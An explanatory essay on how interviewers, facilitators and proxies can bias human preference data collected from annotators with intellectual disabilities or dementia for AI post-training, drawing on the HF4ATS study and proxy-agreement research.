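# How helpers and proxies shape preference data from annotators who need support

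## Preference data, annotators who need support, and their helpers

Preference data show which of two AI outputs a person judged to be better. Developers use them after a language model's main training to steer it towards answers that people find clearer, kinder or more useful. The people who make these judgments are called annotators. Most of them read two texts on a screen and click on the better one, but some cannot work that way. Adults with intellectual disabilities, people with dementia and people who do not speak may need someone beside them to explain the task, help them reach an answer or communicate it. An annotator who needs this help is a supported annotator, and anyone else who takes part in producing the answer is a helper.

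An interviewer is a helper who asks the questions and writes down the answers. A facilitator explains, prompts or gives physical support. A proxy, who may be a relative, a care worker or another language model, answers in the annotator's place. The helper effect is the difference between the recorded answer and the one the annotator would have given without the helper's influence. Nobody can observe that second answer directly. Because the annotator might not be able to answer at all without help, the useful comparison is with a hypothetical session in which the annotator gets all the help without being steered.

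### From a choice to a training signal

A preference pair consists of two outputs, usually replies to the same prompt, and a record of which one the annotator chose. Annotators often give more detail than that. Lambert's *Lecture 8*, from a course on post-training (the work developers do on a model after its main training), shows a five-point scale with a tie in the middle. It also shows an eight-point scale from Anthropic's early work on Claude, which has no tie and so forces the annotator to favor one output. Almost every developer then reduces the answer to "chosen" and "rejected".

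To turn such records into numbers, developers use a statistical model that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. It assigns each output a score, r, and makes the chance of choosing A over B a logistic function of the difference between the two scores:

$$P(A \text{ over } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

Equal scores give a chance of 50%, a gap of 1 in A's favour gives about 73%, and a gap of 2 gives about 88%. Developers train a network called a reward model to produce these scores, adjusting it to make the recorded choices as probable as possible under the formula. Reinforcement learning then trains the language model to produce high-scoring outputs. Direct preference optimization (DPO) does not use a separate reward model. It scores an output by how much more probable the language model makes it than the untuned version did, and trains the language model directly on the pairs.

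Neither method accounts for the reasons behind a choice. Lambert points out that the single score combines the effects of the annotator's psychology and culture, the interface, and the framing of the comparison. The score also includes any effect of a helper's tone of voice.

### What the data are for in 2026

Developers use preference data for less than the textbook account suggests. According to *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to reinforcement learning in post-training, they often skip preference tuning when they train models for reasoning and agent work, where a program can check the result. The *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026), for example, describes a model whose reinforcement learning prompts all had an unambiguous automatic check. Its developers therefore saw no need for a reward model, whose noise might have swamped the training signal.

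Where no such check exists, human comparisons are still used. *JudgmentBench* (2026) names two dominant kinds of supervision for these domains, preference judgments and rubrics (lists of criteria against which a judge scores an output). Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.8 has a section on crowd workers, and their tasks include preference selection, according to the part of the card reproduced by ConductAtlas (2026), a service that tracks companies' policy documents. Zhang, Milli and colleagues at Meta (2026) released 233,319 new comparisons from annotators in five countries with their paper *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*.

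Old labels can also affect new models through reward models. *Rufus-Air* (2026), an open post-training recipe, uses no newly collected annotations. It takes prompts from a public preference dataset, leaves out the dataset's human choices during training, and scores everything with an existing open reward model. Any slant that a reward model picks up from its own training data can pass in this way to models whose developers had no contact with annotators.

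So the remaining demand is for judgments no program can make, such as whether an explanation is clear to a reader with an intellectual disability. A German text-simplification dataset already contains such judgments.

### Whose judgments, and why their own

Whether someone is a supported annotator depends on how well the task suits the person, not on diagnosis alone. The same woman might compare two short sentences alone but need help with two long emails. Roberts and Abery (2023), in *A person-centered approach to home and community-based services outcome measurement*, describe the range of difficulties among the more than 2.5 million people who receive disability services in the United States. Some have trouble understanding questions, recalling information accurately or making comparisons. Others understand well enough but have great difficulty expressing what they think. Judging a preference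 pair requires making a comparison, which is one of the harder tasks in that list.

*Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) distinguishes three roles that annotators can play. Which of these the developer has in mind determines whether it is worth helping annotators to answer for themselves when a care worker could answer for them in a minute.

Under *extension*, annotators should answer as the designers would. OpenAI's InstructGPT project roughly followed this approach, and tended to turn away applicants who agreed with the researchers less than 75% of the time. A developer with this aim has no special reason to seek out supported annotators, and a helper who steers them towards the guidelines is arguably doing their job.

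Under *evidence*, annotators know something the designers do not. Coyne draws on standpoint epistemology, the view that people in a given position can often see harms that outsiders miss. When a person gets lost in a long reply, their confusion is evidence about long replies, and a helper who removes signs of it from the data destroys the information the developer paid for.

Under *authority*, annotators have a say because they are members of a representative group. Even a proxy who always guesses correctly can't substitute for the person, who would have had no part in the decision. Authority is also the hardest role for a small project to claim. Coyne ties it to random or representative selection, and a dozen residents put forward by a care provider were not selected in either way. For most datasets of this kind, it is more defensible to describe the annotators' role as evidence.

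Roberts and Abery, writing about disability services, also favor direct answers. They cite earlier research in which most people had a hard time understanding what others want or when others are satisfied, and they report that proxy answers become less valid as questions become more subjective. This matters for preference data because asking annotators which reply they like better is a highly subjective question.

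Zhang and colleagues balanced their dataset on age, gender and ethnicity, which does not guarantee that it includes people who need support. Even when these people are included, the options limit what their choices can reveal, as Zhang and colleagues also show. Someone who wants a mamey but has to choose between an apple and a banana leaves no record of wanting the mamey. Similarly, if both replies in a pair are dense, an annotator who wanted a plain one will still mark one of them as "preferred".

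An impairment affects what a person can understand, remember or express, but a setting can make a person vulnerable whatever their abilities. For example, a man with a physical disability and no cognitive difficulty may depend on staff to get out of bed. He understands both replies, but if the interviewer is one of those staff, or if he suspects that the "AI project" could affect his support, he may choose whichever reply seems likely to please. This worry can be reasonable, because Roberts and Abery describe extremely long waiting lists for these services in most of the United States, so he has good reason not to risk his place. Simpler wording would not help him, though an interviewer from outside the service might. A woman with an intellectual disability who is sitting with a trusted friend and afraid of nobody may feel free to answer but have trouble understanding the replies or expressing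 a preference. Many supported annotators have both problems, and a session that fixes one may not fix the other.

### One comparison, five points of entry

A helper can be involved at five points: choosing who takes part, asking the question, forming the answer, expressing it, and recording it. An invented case shows how these differ. A developer wants to know which of two replies better explains how to cancel a doctor's appointment. Reply A is four short sentences, and Reply B is longer and warmer. The annotator is a man with an intellectual disability who lives in a staffed home and would choose A on his own.

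Someone first has to decide whether the resident takes part. The manager of the home suggests residents who talk easily and seldom complain. If he is not among them, his vote for A is never collected, so checking the collected answers won't reveal it. A filter like InstructGPT's can also exclude him later for disagreeing too often.

Suppose the annotator takes part. The interviewer reads both replies aloud, and B sounds warmer because it was written that way. "Which one is nicer?" favours B, while "Which one would help you more?" might not. "Do you like this one?", asked straight after B, invites acquiescence, which is saying yes whatever the question. Even a neutral question leaves position bias, the habit of choosing an option because of where it appears. Roberts and Abery cite findings that people with intellectual disabilities show both acquiescence and a pull towards the most recent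 option, and that their answers become more biased as questions become more demanding.

While the annotator is deciding, a facilitator explains the word "receptionist", which he needed. The facilitator adds that B also tells him what to say if the receptionist is cross. This is true, but it gives him a reason to choose B that he had not found himself. I doubt any rule could cleanly sort such remarks into help and influence, since one sentence can be both.

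He then has to communicate his answer, which is simple if he can speak. If he points, his finger may land between two cards, leaving the facilitator to decide which one he meant. A facilitator who physically supports him, such as with a hand under his arm, may also move his finger without noticing. This raises the question of whose judgment the answer expresses.

Last, the interviewer records the answer. The annotator said, "They're both good, but that one's long." The form has no box for a tie, so the interviewer ticks B, and the remark about length is lost. *A Six-Dimensional Taxonomy of Post-Training Adaptation Techniques with Applications in AI Governance* (2026) lists annotators' demographics, selection criteria and agreement among the information that should accompany training data. That information should also include whether a helper was present and what the helper's role was.

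A proxy takes over the middle three points. The man's sister is asked the question, forms the answer and gives it, though he still counts as the person whose preference the dataset contains, and someone still records a choice. Roberts and Abery describe one arrangement in between, a proxy-assisted method in which the proxy and the person answer together. In a study of healthcare experiences that they cite, this method reduced bias compared with a proxy alone but still had more potential for bias than self-report.

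Whichever route the answer took, the training file has the same line in it: B chosen, A rejected.

### Random and directional error

These records can contain two kinds of error. Random errors, such as an interviewer ticking the wrong box or a tired annotator pointing at whichever card is closer, favour no particular kind of output over many pairs. They make the scores less precise and the gaps between outputs look smaller than they are, but with enough pairs the better output still tends to score higher.

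If a facilitator likes warm, long replies and lets it show, the resulting errors are directional, favoring such replies, and a larger dataset only makes the developer more confident of the wrong result. Even a few changed choices can matter. If 73 annotators in 100 would choose A, changing ten of those choices to B roughly halves the gap in scores.

Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes human preference data as high in noise and low in bias. The low bias is a fair reason to accept the noise. But a helper who attends hundreds of sessions can bias the data, because one person's taste then enters it under many annotators' names.

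The same habit can produce random or systematic error, depending on the study's design. An annotator who always picks the second option adds only random error if the outputs appear in random order, but biases the data toward the new model if its reply always comes second.

### Measuring agreement

Studies of helpers mostly report one of three statistics, and each can miss a directional error.

Kappa measures how far two sets of answers agree beyond chance. With observed agreement p_o and the agreement expected by chance p_e, it is

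$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

so 0 is chance level and 1 is perfect. Suppose an annotator and a proxy each judge 100 pairs, one short reply against one long, and agree on 80. If the 20 disagreements split evenly and each of them chose the short reply 50 times, chance agreement is 0.5 and kappa is 0.60. Now suppose that in all 20 disagreements the annotator chose the short reply and the proxy the long one, so that the annotator chose short 60 times and the proxy 40. Chance agreement falls to 0.48 and kappa *rises*, to about 0.62. The second proxy is the more dangerous one for training and has the slightly better kappa. Anyone reading such a study should look for the direction of the disagreements.

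Coyne argues that agreement statistics are unsuitable when developers want annotators' differing preferences, since there is no reason to expect different people to agree. This objection does not apply to this use of kappa, because both answers are supposed to express one person's preference. However, if the proxy was in the room while the annotator answered, high agreement may result from the proxy's influence.

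The intraclass correlation is the share of the variation in answers that lies between groups, for instance between interviewers. It is 0 when knowing who asked the questions doesn't help predict the answers, and 1 when everyone who had the same interviewer gave the same answer. It isolates differences between interviewers only if annotators were paired with them more or less at random. When each interviewer covers one care home, the figure also includes differences between the homes. If every interviewer favours long replies to the same degree, the intraclass correlation can be zero even though all the data are skewed.

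Ordinary correlation measures whether two sets of ratings rise and fall together, ignoring their average levels. If three people rate their lives 3, 4 and 5, and their caregivers rate those lives 2, 3 and 4, the correlation is a perfect 1 even though every caregiver's rating is a point too low. Studies show a similar pattern in practice. Roberts and Abery report correlations of .69 to .89 on quality-of-life questionnaires between people with intellectual and developmental disabilities and caregivers who knew them well. Yet most studies found that people rated their own satisfaction higher than family and staff rated it.

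How much such a gap matters for preference data depends on what annotators are asked to do. If they rate single outputs as acceptable or not, a proxy who scores everything a point too low will reject some outputs the annotator would have accepted. If they choose between two outputs, a uniform shift cancels out, because the Bradley-Terry formula uses only the difference between the two scores. But a shift that depends on some feature of the output doesn't cancel when the two outputs differ in that feature. A care worker who marks down short replies because they seem childish will change which reply wins in some pairs, even though the care worker's ratings may still correlate fairly well with the annotator's own across a varied set of outputs.

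## Datasets already collected from people with disabilities

HF4ATS (Human Feedback for Automatic Text Simplification) is a German dataset of judgments about which of two texts is easier to understand. Gao, Johnson and colleagues (2025) describe in *Evaluating the Effectiveness of Direct Preference Optimization* how they collected it from fifteen adults with mild to moderate intellectual disabilities and trained language models on the choices. Four experts in text simplification judged the same pairs, so the two groups can be compared.

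### How the sessions worked

The pairs began as sentences from Austrian news stories. Three language models, which the team had already trained on professional simplifications, wrote 20 simpler versions of each sentence. Thirteen fluent German speakers with a background in computational linguistics then picked two versions by the same model that simplified the sentence in different ways, for instance by splitting it or by dropping a detail. They produced 3,037 pairs and, by choosing them, decided which differences the annotators could vote on.

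The project's Austrian partner ran 15 sessions, each with one to ten of the annotators, who earned 10 euros an hour. An educational coordinator read out the instructions and the consent form, both in simplified language, and demonstrated the task with examples. Each annotator then logged in on a tablet and worked independently while the coordinator supervised. The screen showed two simplifications side by side, each with a button reading "I understand this text better" in German. It omitted the original sentence to reduce the annotators' reading, and it had no button for a tie. The annotators were adults with an average age of 27, so the results may not apply to children or to people with dementia.

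The annotators tapped their own choices and the tablet saved them, so nobody had to interpret a pointing finger or fill in a form. The coordinator could still influence how annotators understood the task and what they thought about while deciding. "Supervised" could mean fixing a log-in or explaining a hard word, and Gao and colleagues do not describe what the coordinator did when an annotator got stuck.

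The experts learned the task from an instruction sheet and a tutorial video. Two of them also saw the original sentence. So the groups differed in disability, training and the help they got, and a gap between their results could come from any of these.

### What the two groups chose

To measure consistency, the team aimed to show each annotator 40 to 45 pairs twice, and to show a similar number of pairs to several annotators. The two texts in each pair appeared in random order each time.

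| Measure | Adults with intellectual disabilities | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Same annotator, repeated pair (kappa) | −0.045 to 0.300 | 0.376 to 0.755 |
| Different annotators, same pair (alpha) | −0.016 to 0.019 | 0.248 to 0.536 |
| Left-hand text chosen | 36.65% | 47.44% |
| Pairs judged per hour | about 60 | about 180 |
| Win rate after training | 0.44 to 0.52 | about 0.61 |

Like kappa, alpha measures agreement beyond chance, but it works for more than two annotators at once. The speeds come from a final round in which only four of the fifteen adults took part.

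In a rough model where an annotator has a firm favorite in some pairs and guesses in the rest, kappa is close to the share of pairs with a firm favorite. Ten of the fifteen adults have a kappa, and the average is about 0.07, which would mean a firm favorite in about 7 pairs out of 100. Each adult had so few repeats that someone who guessed every time could easily get a kappa anywhere between −0.3 and 0.3, so even the highest, 0.300, is barely distinguishable from guessing.

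Gao and colleagues then used DPO to train each of the three models twice, once on each group's choices. Their win rate is the share of held-out pairs in which the trained model scores the chosen text above the rejected one, so guessing would give 0.50 on average. Models trained on the experts' choices reached about 0.61 on the experts' held-out pairs. Models trained on the choices of the adults with intellectual disabilities got 0.52, 0.51 and 0.44 on that group's held-out pairs. With roughly 300 test pairs, guessing would usually give between 0.44 and 0.56.

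When the team trained only on the four most self-consistent adults, two of the win rates rose, to 0.61 and 0.58, while the third fell to 0.51. Some people's choices may therefore contain a usable signal. But a developer who filters this way gets a model of only four people's taste, and because the kappas are so noisy, those four were selected partly by chance.

The expert-trained models predicted the choices of those same four adults with no more than about 50% accuracy. Gao and colleagues take this as a sign that expert preferences carry over poorly to the people the texts are for. They may be right, but if someone's answers are mostly guesses, no model can predict them well, even one trained on the preferences of experts who know exactly what that person finds easy.

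In the last round, the four adults with intellectual disabilities and the four experts compared texts from each model before and after DPO. They judged 50 pairs per model and saw only the models trained on their own group's choices. The experts as a group significantly preferred the trained version of one of their three models, and of a second if the team left out one dissenting expert. The adults with intellectual disabilities showed no significant preference for the trained version of any of theirs.

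In fact, they leaned against the trained models, choosing their texts 262 times out of 600 in total, or 44%. If all four had chosen at random, a result that far from half would occur only about once in 500 tries. The team tested only for a preference *in favor of* the trained models, so its test could not detect this. This calculation was made after the fact and covers only the most consistent members of the group, but it suggests that they were not simply guessing and that something about the newer texts put them off. Yet the output of all three models scored as slightly easier than before on a standard German readability formula.

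### Why the answers varied so much

Gao and colleagues report that annotators occasionally struggled when the two texts were similar or equally suitable, and they had to pick one because there was no tie button. But the experts judged the same pairs on a similar screen and repeated their own choices far more often. The missing original sentence does not explain the gap either, because the two experts who worked without it scored 0.420 and 0.745, much like the two who had it (0.376 and 0.755). Similar pairs could still explain much of the gap if experts have learned to notice differences that don't make a text any easier for someone else.

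Position bias certainly affected the choices. The adults with intellectual disabilities picked the right-hand text 63% of the time, although the order was random. Side alone must therefore have decided at least about 27% of their choices. The true share is higher if some people favored the left and others the right, since those habits cancel out in the average. People would normally read the right-hand text last, which fits the bias towards the most recent option that Roberts and Abery describe.

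Choosing by side lowers kappa, because a text that was on the right the first time may be on the left the second. But if side had decided only that 27%, and the annotators had otherwise been perfectly consistent, kappa would still have been 0.5 or higher. So either position bias was much more common than the average shows, or something else also lowered kappa. Each annotator's share of left-hand choices would help show which.

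Fatigue is another possible explanation. If each pair took a minute, the roughly 3,000 choices in the training and test data would require about 50 hours of reading, and the material was demanding. One example concerns the former treasurer of an association who is about to become a political party's finance officer. Gao and colleagues do not report how long the sessions lasted or whether answers became less consistent towards the end, so this explanation is only a guess.

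They also raise the possibility that the group's preferences were more diverse. This can explain why annotators disagreed with one another, but not why individuals gave different answers when a pair was repeated. Someone who always prefers short sentences and someone who always prefers familiar words will often choose differently, but each would answer repeated pairs consistently.

### Whether the coordinator steered the choices

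Gao and colleagues did not test for a helper effect, but their figures make it unlikely that the coordinator consistently steered many of the choices towards one type of text. If the coordinator had shown a steady preference, for example for shorter texts, annotators who followed it would have chosen the shorter text both times a pair came up, which would have raised kappa. They would also have chosen the same texts as one another, which would have raised alpha, but both figures are close to zero.

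Other kinds of influence could leave the figures low. A coordinator who nods or frowns at people's choices inconsistently only adds noise. A coordinator might also have tapped the right-hand button in every example while demonstrating the task, and so taught annotators to tap right. Because the order of the texts was random, that habit would produce both a right-hand lean and poor repeat scores, which is what the team found. This is speculation, since the paper gives no details of the examples, but alternating the sides in a demonstration is an easy precaution.

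The design cannot isolate the helper effect because every session had a coordinator. The experts cannot serve as a comparison group because they differ from the participants in too many other ways. Measuring the effect would have required deliberately varying the help, for example by assigning different coordinators at random.

If each answer came with a session number and the supervisor's name or code, someone with the data could learn more about whether supervisors influenced the answers. Gao and colleagues mention only one field in the public release, which marks whether an answer went into the DPO data. Anyone planning to reuse HF4ATS should first check for session and helper fields, and ask the team for them if they are missing.

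### Judging one text at a time

As a remedy, Gao and colleagues propose dropping comparisons and using KTO (Kahneman-Tversky optimization), a training method that needs only a "desirable" or "undesirable" label on a single output. The annotator doesn't have to keep one text in mind while reading another. Showing only one output also removes left-right bias.

The drawback of single labels is acquiescence. An annotator with a coordinator nearby may well answer yes to "Is this text easy to understand?" out of politeness. When each text is labeled on its own, a general tendency to approve doesn't cancel out as it would in a comparison between two texts.

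There is a little evidence on how people with intellectual disabilities make judgments of this sort. *A Human-in/on-the-Loop Framework for Accessible Text Generation* (Moreno and Martínez, 2026) summarizes an experiment by Alarcon and colleagues, who asked 25 people with intellectual disabilities and 25 older adults whether proposed synonyms suited a difficult word in its context. The people with intellectual disabilities rejected every synonym in 7.6% of cases, against 16.6% for the older adults, but the two groups accepted every synonym at nearly the same rate (24.9% and 24.5%, respectively). Moreno and Martínez suggest that the participants with intellectual disabilities were more flexible in their judgments. This fits the numbers better than acquiescence does, because people who say yes to everything should also accept the full set more often. The sample is small, and judging a single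 word is easier than judging a whole text, so a project that switches to single labels should still include some texts that nobody could find easy.

Gao and colleagues also suggest reusing the existing HF4ATS pairs for KTO by splitting them and labeling the chosen texts desirable and the rejected ones undesirable. They have not tried this, and it seems doubtful. An annotator who found both texts easy, and tapped one because the screen required it, did not judge the other undesirable. Splitting the pairs also would not remove the bias toward the text on the right, so some texts would be labeled undesirable only because they appeared on the left.

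### What other projects disclose about help

In *LIVS*, Mushkani, Nayak and colleagues (2025) asked 18 people in Montreal to compare AI-generated images of parks, streets and other public spaces. They recruited through community organizations, including disability groups, and some annotators had disabilities. The main dataset has 37,710 comparisons. For each pair, annotators moved a slider towards the better image on up to three criteria, such as accessibility or comfort. The team had planned to show six criteria at once, but pilot participants found that too difficult.

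Unlike the HF4ATS screen, the slider had a neutral midpoint, and people often chose it. When the team compared an image model trained on these preferences with the original, 700 answers favored the trained model, 300 favored the original and about 1,100 were neutral. *The urban right to AI* (Mushkani, 2026) argues that developers should treat the neutral answers as information and not force them into training.

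The main text of the paper describes an accessible web interface and a long series of workshops, but not any help that individual annotators had during their two-week batches. It is therefore unclear whether, for example, an annotator with limited hand movement moved the slider or told someone else where to put it. Participants used the workshops to agree on what the criteria meant, and in one session small groups tried out the annotation platform with an urban architect. Two annotators who joined later and missed the workshops showed no clear preference between the trained and the original model, while most of the others favored the trained one. Mushkani and colleagues suggest that the missed workshops may be the reason, though with two people it could easily be chance. If that explanation is right, preparation alone can change what annotators prefer, even without a helper during annotation.

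Whether this counts as a helper effect depends on what the developer wants to know. A city that wants residents' considered views has good reason to hold workshops first. A developer who wants first impressions of an image should avoid workshops, or at least record who attended them.

A Microsoft team describes its own influence much more fully. For *Engaging Communities Meaningfully in Defining Disability Representation for AI Image Generation*, Thieme, Marques and colleagues (2026) worked for three months with three organizations: one for people with vision impairments in Kenya, one for people of short stature in Kenya and one for people with dwarfism in the United States. A project lead from each organization built a library of 400 images that showed the community well, then rated about 300 AI-generated images from 1 (very bad) to 5 (very good).

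The team reports that it paid the organizations, taught the leads about AI in webinars and held individual support sessions. It also removed clearly offensive images before the rating to protect the leads, so a model using the ratings would be trained on few of the worst cases. Thieme and colleagues also acknowledge that the structure of their software steered how the leads defined good representation. For instance, when the leads were unsure which objects in a picture to label, the team narrowed the categories and capped the number of labels.

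Most usefully, they list which groups were absent from each organization's consultation, along with whom the lead consulted. The Kenyan vision-impairment workshop had 16 participants, all from Nairobi, and included no rural members or schoolchildren. Some participants worried that pictures of rural life would reinforce stereotypes. The lead proposed asking rural members, and later added farming to the library after meeting blind and partially sighted farmers. Readers could not tell from the final ratings alone how much depended on those visits.

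Three people did all the rating. Thieme and colleagues describe the organizations as "proxies" for their communities, and the American one has over 7,500 members, including many relatives of average height. Members helped define what a good picture was, but the lead decided whether a particular picture met that standard. In HF4ATS, by contrast, the coordinator helped but each annotator made the choice.

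Other recent accessibility projects rely largely on professionals or language models. For *Template-Based Text-to-Image Alignment for Language Accessibility* (2025), four specialists in accessible communication were paid 120 Swiss francs an hour to judge images meant to accompany simplified texts. For *German4All* (2025), GPT-4 rewrote German texts at different reading levels, and the team checked the results using a language model judge and feedback from 16 people. *A Multilingual Human Annotated Corpus of Original and Easy-to-Read Texts* (2026) defends the use of professional simplifiers as "by far the best way to produce high quality data", but concedes that they find much of their expertise hard to explain.

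Using professionals as annotators avoids the practical problems of a supported session, and the HF4ATS experts were far more consistent than the adults with intellectual disabilities. But consistency only shows that the experts have a stable opinion about what is easy to read, and that opinion could be wrong for these readers.

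## How well relatives and staff know another person's preferences

The usual argument for letting a proxy answer in an annotator's place is that a mother or care worker knows that particular reader, sometimes very well, whereas simplification experts choose for a whole group of readers. The closest evidence on whether this works comes from outside AI. Researchers have asked people with disabilities and their proxies to rate the disabled person's life, and they have asked relatives to guess which medical treatment a patient would choose. In both kinds of study the person can also answer, so researchers can compare the proxy's answers with the person's own.

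### Two ratings of the same life

Schmidt, Power and colleagues (2010), in *Self and proxy rating of quality of life in adults*, report on DISQOL, a study of 614 adults with intellectual disabilities at six international centers. Their 874 proxies included relatives and professional carers. The adults' ratings of their own lives correlated only moderately with their proxies' ratings in each of the five areas of life. Average ratings differed on most items, and the adults generally gave the higher rating, except on two items about physical health. The gap depended mainly on how well the proxy knew the person and how severe the disability was.

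Proxies can also get a group's average right while being wrong about nearly everyone in it. *The reporters' agreement in assessing the quality of life of young people* (Berástegui, Santos and Suárez, 2021) reports something close to this. It compared 119 students with intellectual disabilities in Madrid, all living at home, with one relative each, usually a parent. Both answered the same 72 items. With each student and relative treated as a pair, an intraclass correlation of 0 means that the student's score does not help predict the relative's.

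| Area of life (scores from 9 to 36) | Students' mean | Relatives' mean | Intraclass correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal growth | 29.4 | 28.4 | .32 |
| Interpersonal relations | 29.2 | 28.1 | .28 |
| Self-determination | 27.2 | 26.5 | .27 |
| Physical well-being | 31.1 | 32.6 | .22 |
| Emotional well-being | 29.0 | 29.4 | .18 |
| Social inclusion | 29.1 | 29.8 | .13 |
| Material well-being | 31.9 | 32.9 | .12 |
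| Rights | 28.6 | 30.9 | .12 |

On social inclusion, the average scores from relatives and students are within a point of each other, but a relative's score barely predicts the student's own score. Someone who compared only the averages would wrongly conclude that parents know their children well.

These correlations may somewhat understate how well the relatives' answers match the students'. Most scores are near the top of the scale, which leaves little variation to correlate. The relatives also answered as part of the students' application to a university program, while the students answered after the program had begun, in a group session with a researcher there to explain the items. Parents hoping for a place might describe their child's life a little differently than they would with nothing at stake.

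Other studies found much closer agreement. Burke, Deffew and colleagues (2022), in *Quality of Life Outcomes in a Community Cohort of Adults*, report a correlation of .80 between self-reports and observers' reports in Ireland, similar to the figures that Roberts and Abery give for caregivers who knew the person well. McVilly, Burton-Smith and Davidson (2000), in *Concurrence between subject and proxy ratings of quality of life*, compared the ratings of 24 adults with mild intellectual disabilities with those of their parents or support workers. They found high agreement and very little over- or underestimation, which they attribute to a standardized questionnaire and to proxies who had close, regular contact with the person. Jacinto, Rodrigues and colleagues (2023), in *Quality of Life in Individuals with Intellectual and Developmental Disabilities*, found little exact agreement among 21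 pairs. Between 14% and 29% of the pairs gave the same score, depending on the area of life, and no pair matched on the total.

In *Proxy-Report in Individuals with Intellectual Disability*, Santoro (2022) reviewed 50 articles and described the agreement as mixed, which seems right. Part of the variation comes from the choice of statistic, because a difference in overall level between the two sets of answers lowers this type of intraclass correlation but not an ordinary correlation. That cannot explain the low figures from Madrid, where the overall levels were nearly the same (235.8 for the students and 238.6 for the relatives), so the people, the questionnaire and the relationship must matter too. Berástegui and colleagues also could not predict which pairs would disagree overall. The severity of the disability, the student's IQ, a diagnosis of Down syndrome and whether the mother or the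 father answered made no significant difference. A developer therefore cannot rely on an agreement figure from another project or identify reliable proxies from the annotators' files.

Low agreement can come from problems with the person's own answers. Some of the students' self-report scales were unreliable, especially the one for physical well-being. Acquiescence could also explain why people often rate their lives higher than their proxies do, since someone who says yes to every positive question will seem content. But it doesn't fit the Madrid results well, because the students rated themselves lower than their relatives did on rights, physical well-being and material well-being.

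Proxies are better at describing a group than an individual. *The Lived Experience of People With Intellectual Disability in Community Settings* (2024) asked 87 people with intellectual disabilities and 120 support workers in the UK what made life better or worse. Both groups raised broadly the same themes, such as friendships and having something to do, and differed most over everyday difficulties. Support workers could therefore help a developer decide what kinds of replies to test, but it is harder for them to know which reply a particular person would choose.

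### What proxies can see

A common explanation for these gaps is that proxies can report what they observe but have to guess what someone feels. One study compared ratings from 51 pairs, each a staff member and a relative of the same person with a severe to profound intellectual disability. The two agreed fairly well about the person's general quality of life, but not about inner experiences such as pain or sexual fulfillment.

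Carers describe the same difficulty. In *Exploring the views of being a proxy*, Caiels, Rand and colleagues (2019) held focus groups with 35 paid carers and interviewed eight unpaid carers, most of whom were relatives or friends of the person they cared for. Both groups found it easier to answer on someone's behalf about food and drink than about dignity, because they could watch the person eat.

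The rule that agreement is better on things others can see has exceptions. In Madrid, relatives and students agreed least on rights and material well-being, although money and possessions are visible, and most on personal growth. Hutchinson, Khadka and colleagues (2024), in *Examining interrater agreement between self-report and proxy-report responses*, found that care-home residents and their relatives agreed best on mobility, as the rule predicts, but there was almost no agreement on activities, which a visitor can presumably also see.

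In some of the exceptions, the question is partly about the proxy. *Quality of life in adults with Down syndrome*, a review, reports the widest gap between self-reports and proxy reports on independence, especially among younger adults who felt that their caregivers held them back. The Madrid relatives rated the students' rights more than two points higher than the students did, and Berástegui and colleagues suggest that people who do not experience the unequal treatment may fail to notice it. The same could happen with AI outputs. Suppose a resident asks a chatbot what to do when staff send him to bed at nine. One reply tells him how to complain, and the other advises him to respect the routine. The staff member on duty may be able to judge fairly which reply has shorter sentences, but is a poor choice of proxy for judging which reply the resident would prefer.

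When an annotator compares two replies, a proxy can perhaps see him frown at one of them. Whether he found the other clearer or kinder is much harder to observe, just as pain is harder to observe than mobility.

### Dementia and the carer's own state

Hutchinson and colleagues interviewed 63 residents of Australian care homes, 41 of whom had mild to moderate cognitive impairment. On a scale where 1 is full quality of life and 0 is equivalent to being dead, the residents rated their own lives at 0.77 on average, and their relatives rated those lives at 0.67. The range expected to contain 95% of the gaps between a resident's rating and their relative's was more than 0.85 wide, so knowing that proxies rate about 0.1 too low on average would not help correct a particular proxy's answer.

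Some of the relatives had little basis for judging the person's preferences. Eleven of the 63 reported that they rarely or never visited, although the researchers had looked for relatives who visited regularly. Being a relative does not by itself qualify someone as a proxy, so a developer should ask how often the proxy sees the person and what they do together.

The carer's own health matters as well. Caiels and colleagues list a proxy's depression or pain among the factors that earlier studies had linked to the gap, and Hutchinson and colleagues mention anxiety. Exhaustion may also lead a carer to rate the other person's life lower. But people who are doing badly also tend to be harder to care for, so a burdened carer's low rating could be accurate. Caring often affects the carer's health. In *Feasibility, validity and reliability of the ASCOT-Proxy and ASCOT-Carer among unpaid carers*,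 Silarova, Rand and colleagues (2023) surveyed 313 people in England who looked after someone with dementia, and 296 of them reported that caring had affected their health.

A proxy's general gloom cancels out in preference pairs because it affects both replies equally, but the strain of caregiving could also change which reply the proxy chooses. Suppose one reply encourages a woman with dementia to cook her own lunch and another tells her to wait for her daughter. If her exhausted daughter is the proxy, she may choose the second reply to avoid having to clean the kitchen, even if her mother would prefer the first.

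Many people with dementia do not need a proxy for simple questions. Hutchinson and colleagues cite a study in which residents thought aloud while answering the same questionnaire. It suggested that people who scored at least 17 out of 30 on the Mini Mental State Examination, a standard cognitive test, could answer reliably. Only five of the 63 residents scored lower. Comparing two chatbot replies is harder than rating one's own mobility, so the cutoff would not apply directly, but a diagnosis alone is a bad reason to ask the family instead.

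### Guessing another person's choice

To supply preference data, a proxy has to name the option another person would pick, which is quite different from rating that person's well-being. Medical researchers have studied such predictions for decades, because doctors often need someone to decide for a patient who is unconscious or confused. In most US states, the law assigns the decision to a relative if the patient has not chosen anyone, and requires that relative to make the decision the patient would have made.

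Researchers test how well proxies know patients' preferences by describing a hypothetical illness to patients who can still make their own decisions. The patient says which treatments they would want, and the proxy separately predicts the answers. *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?* (Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler, 2007) summarizes a review of 16 such studies, with 2,595 patient-proxy pairs and 19,526 paired answers. The proxies were right about 68% of the time. Proxies whom the patients had chosen were no more accurate than next of kin, and several studies found that doctors were less accurate.

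*Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia* (Clayton, Supiano and colleagues, 2024) found a median accuracy of 71% for dementia and similar conditions. The middle half of the results fell between 64% and 75%, and the full range was 33% to 100%.

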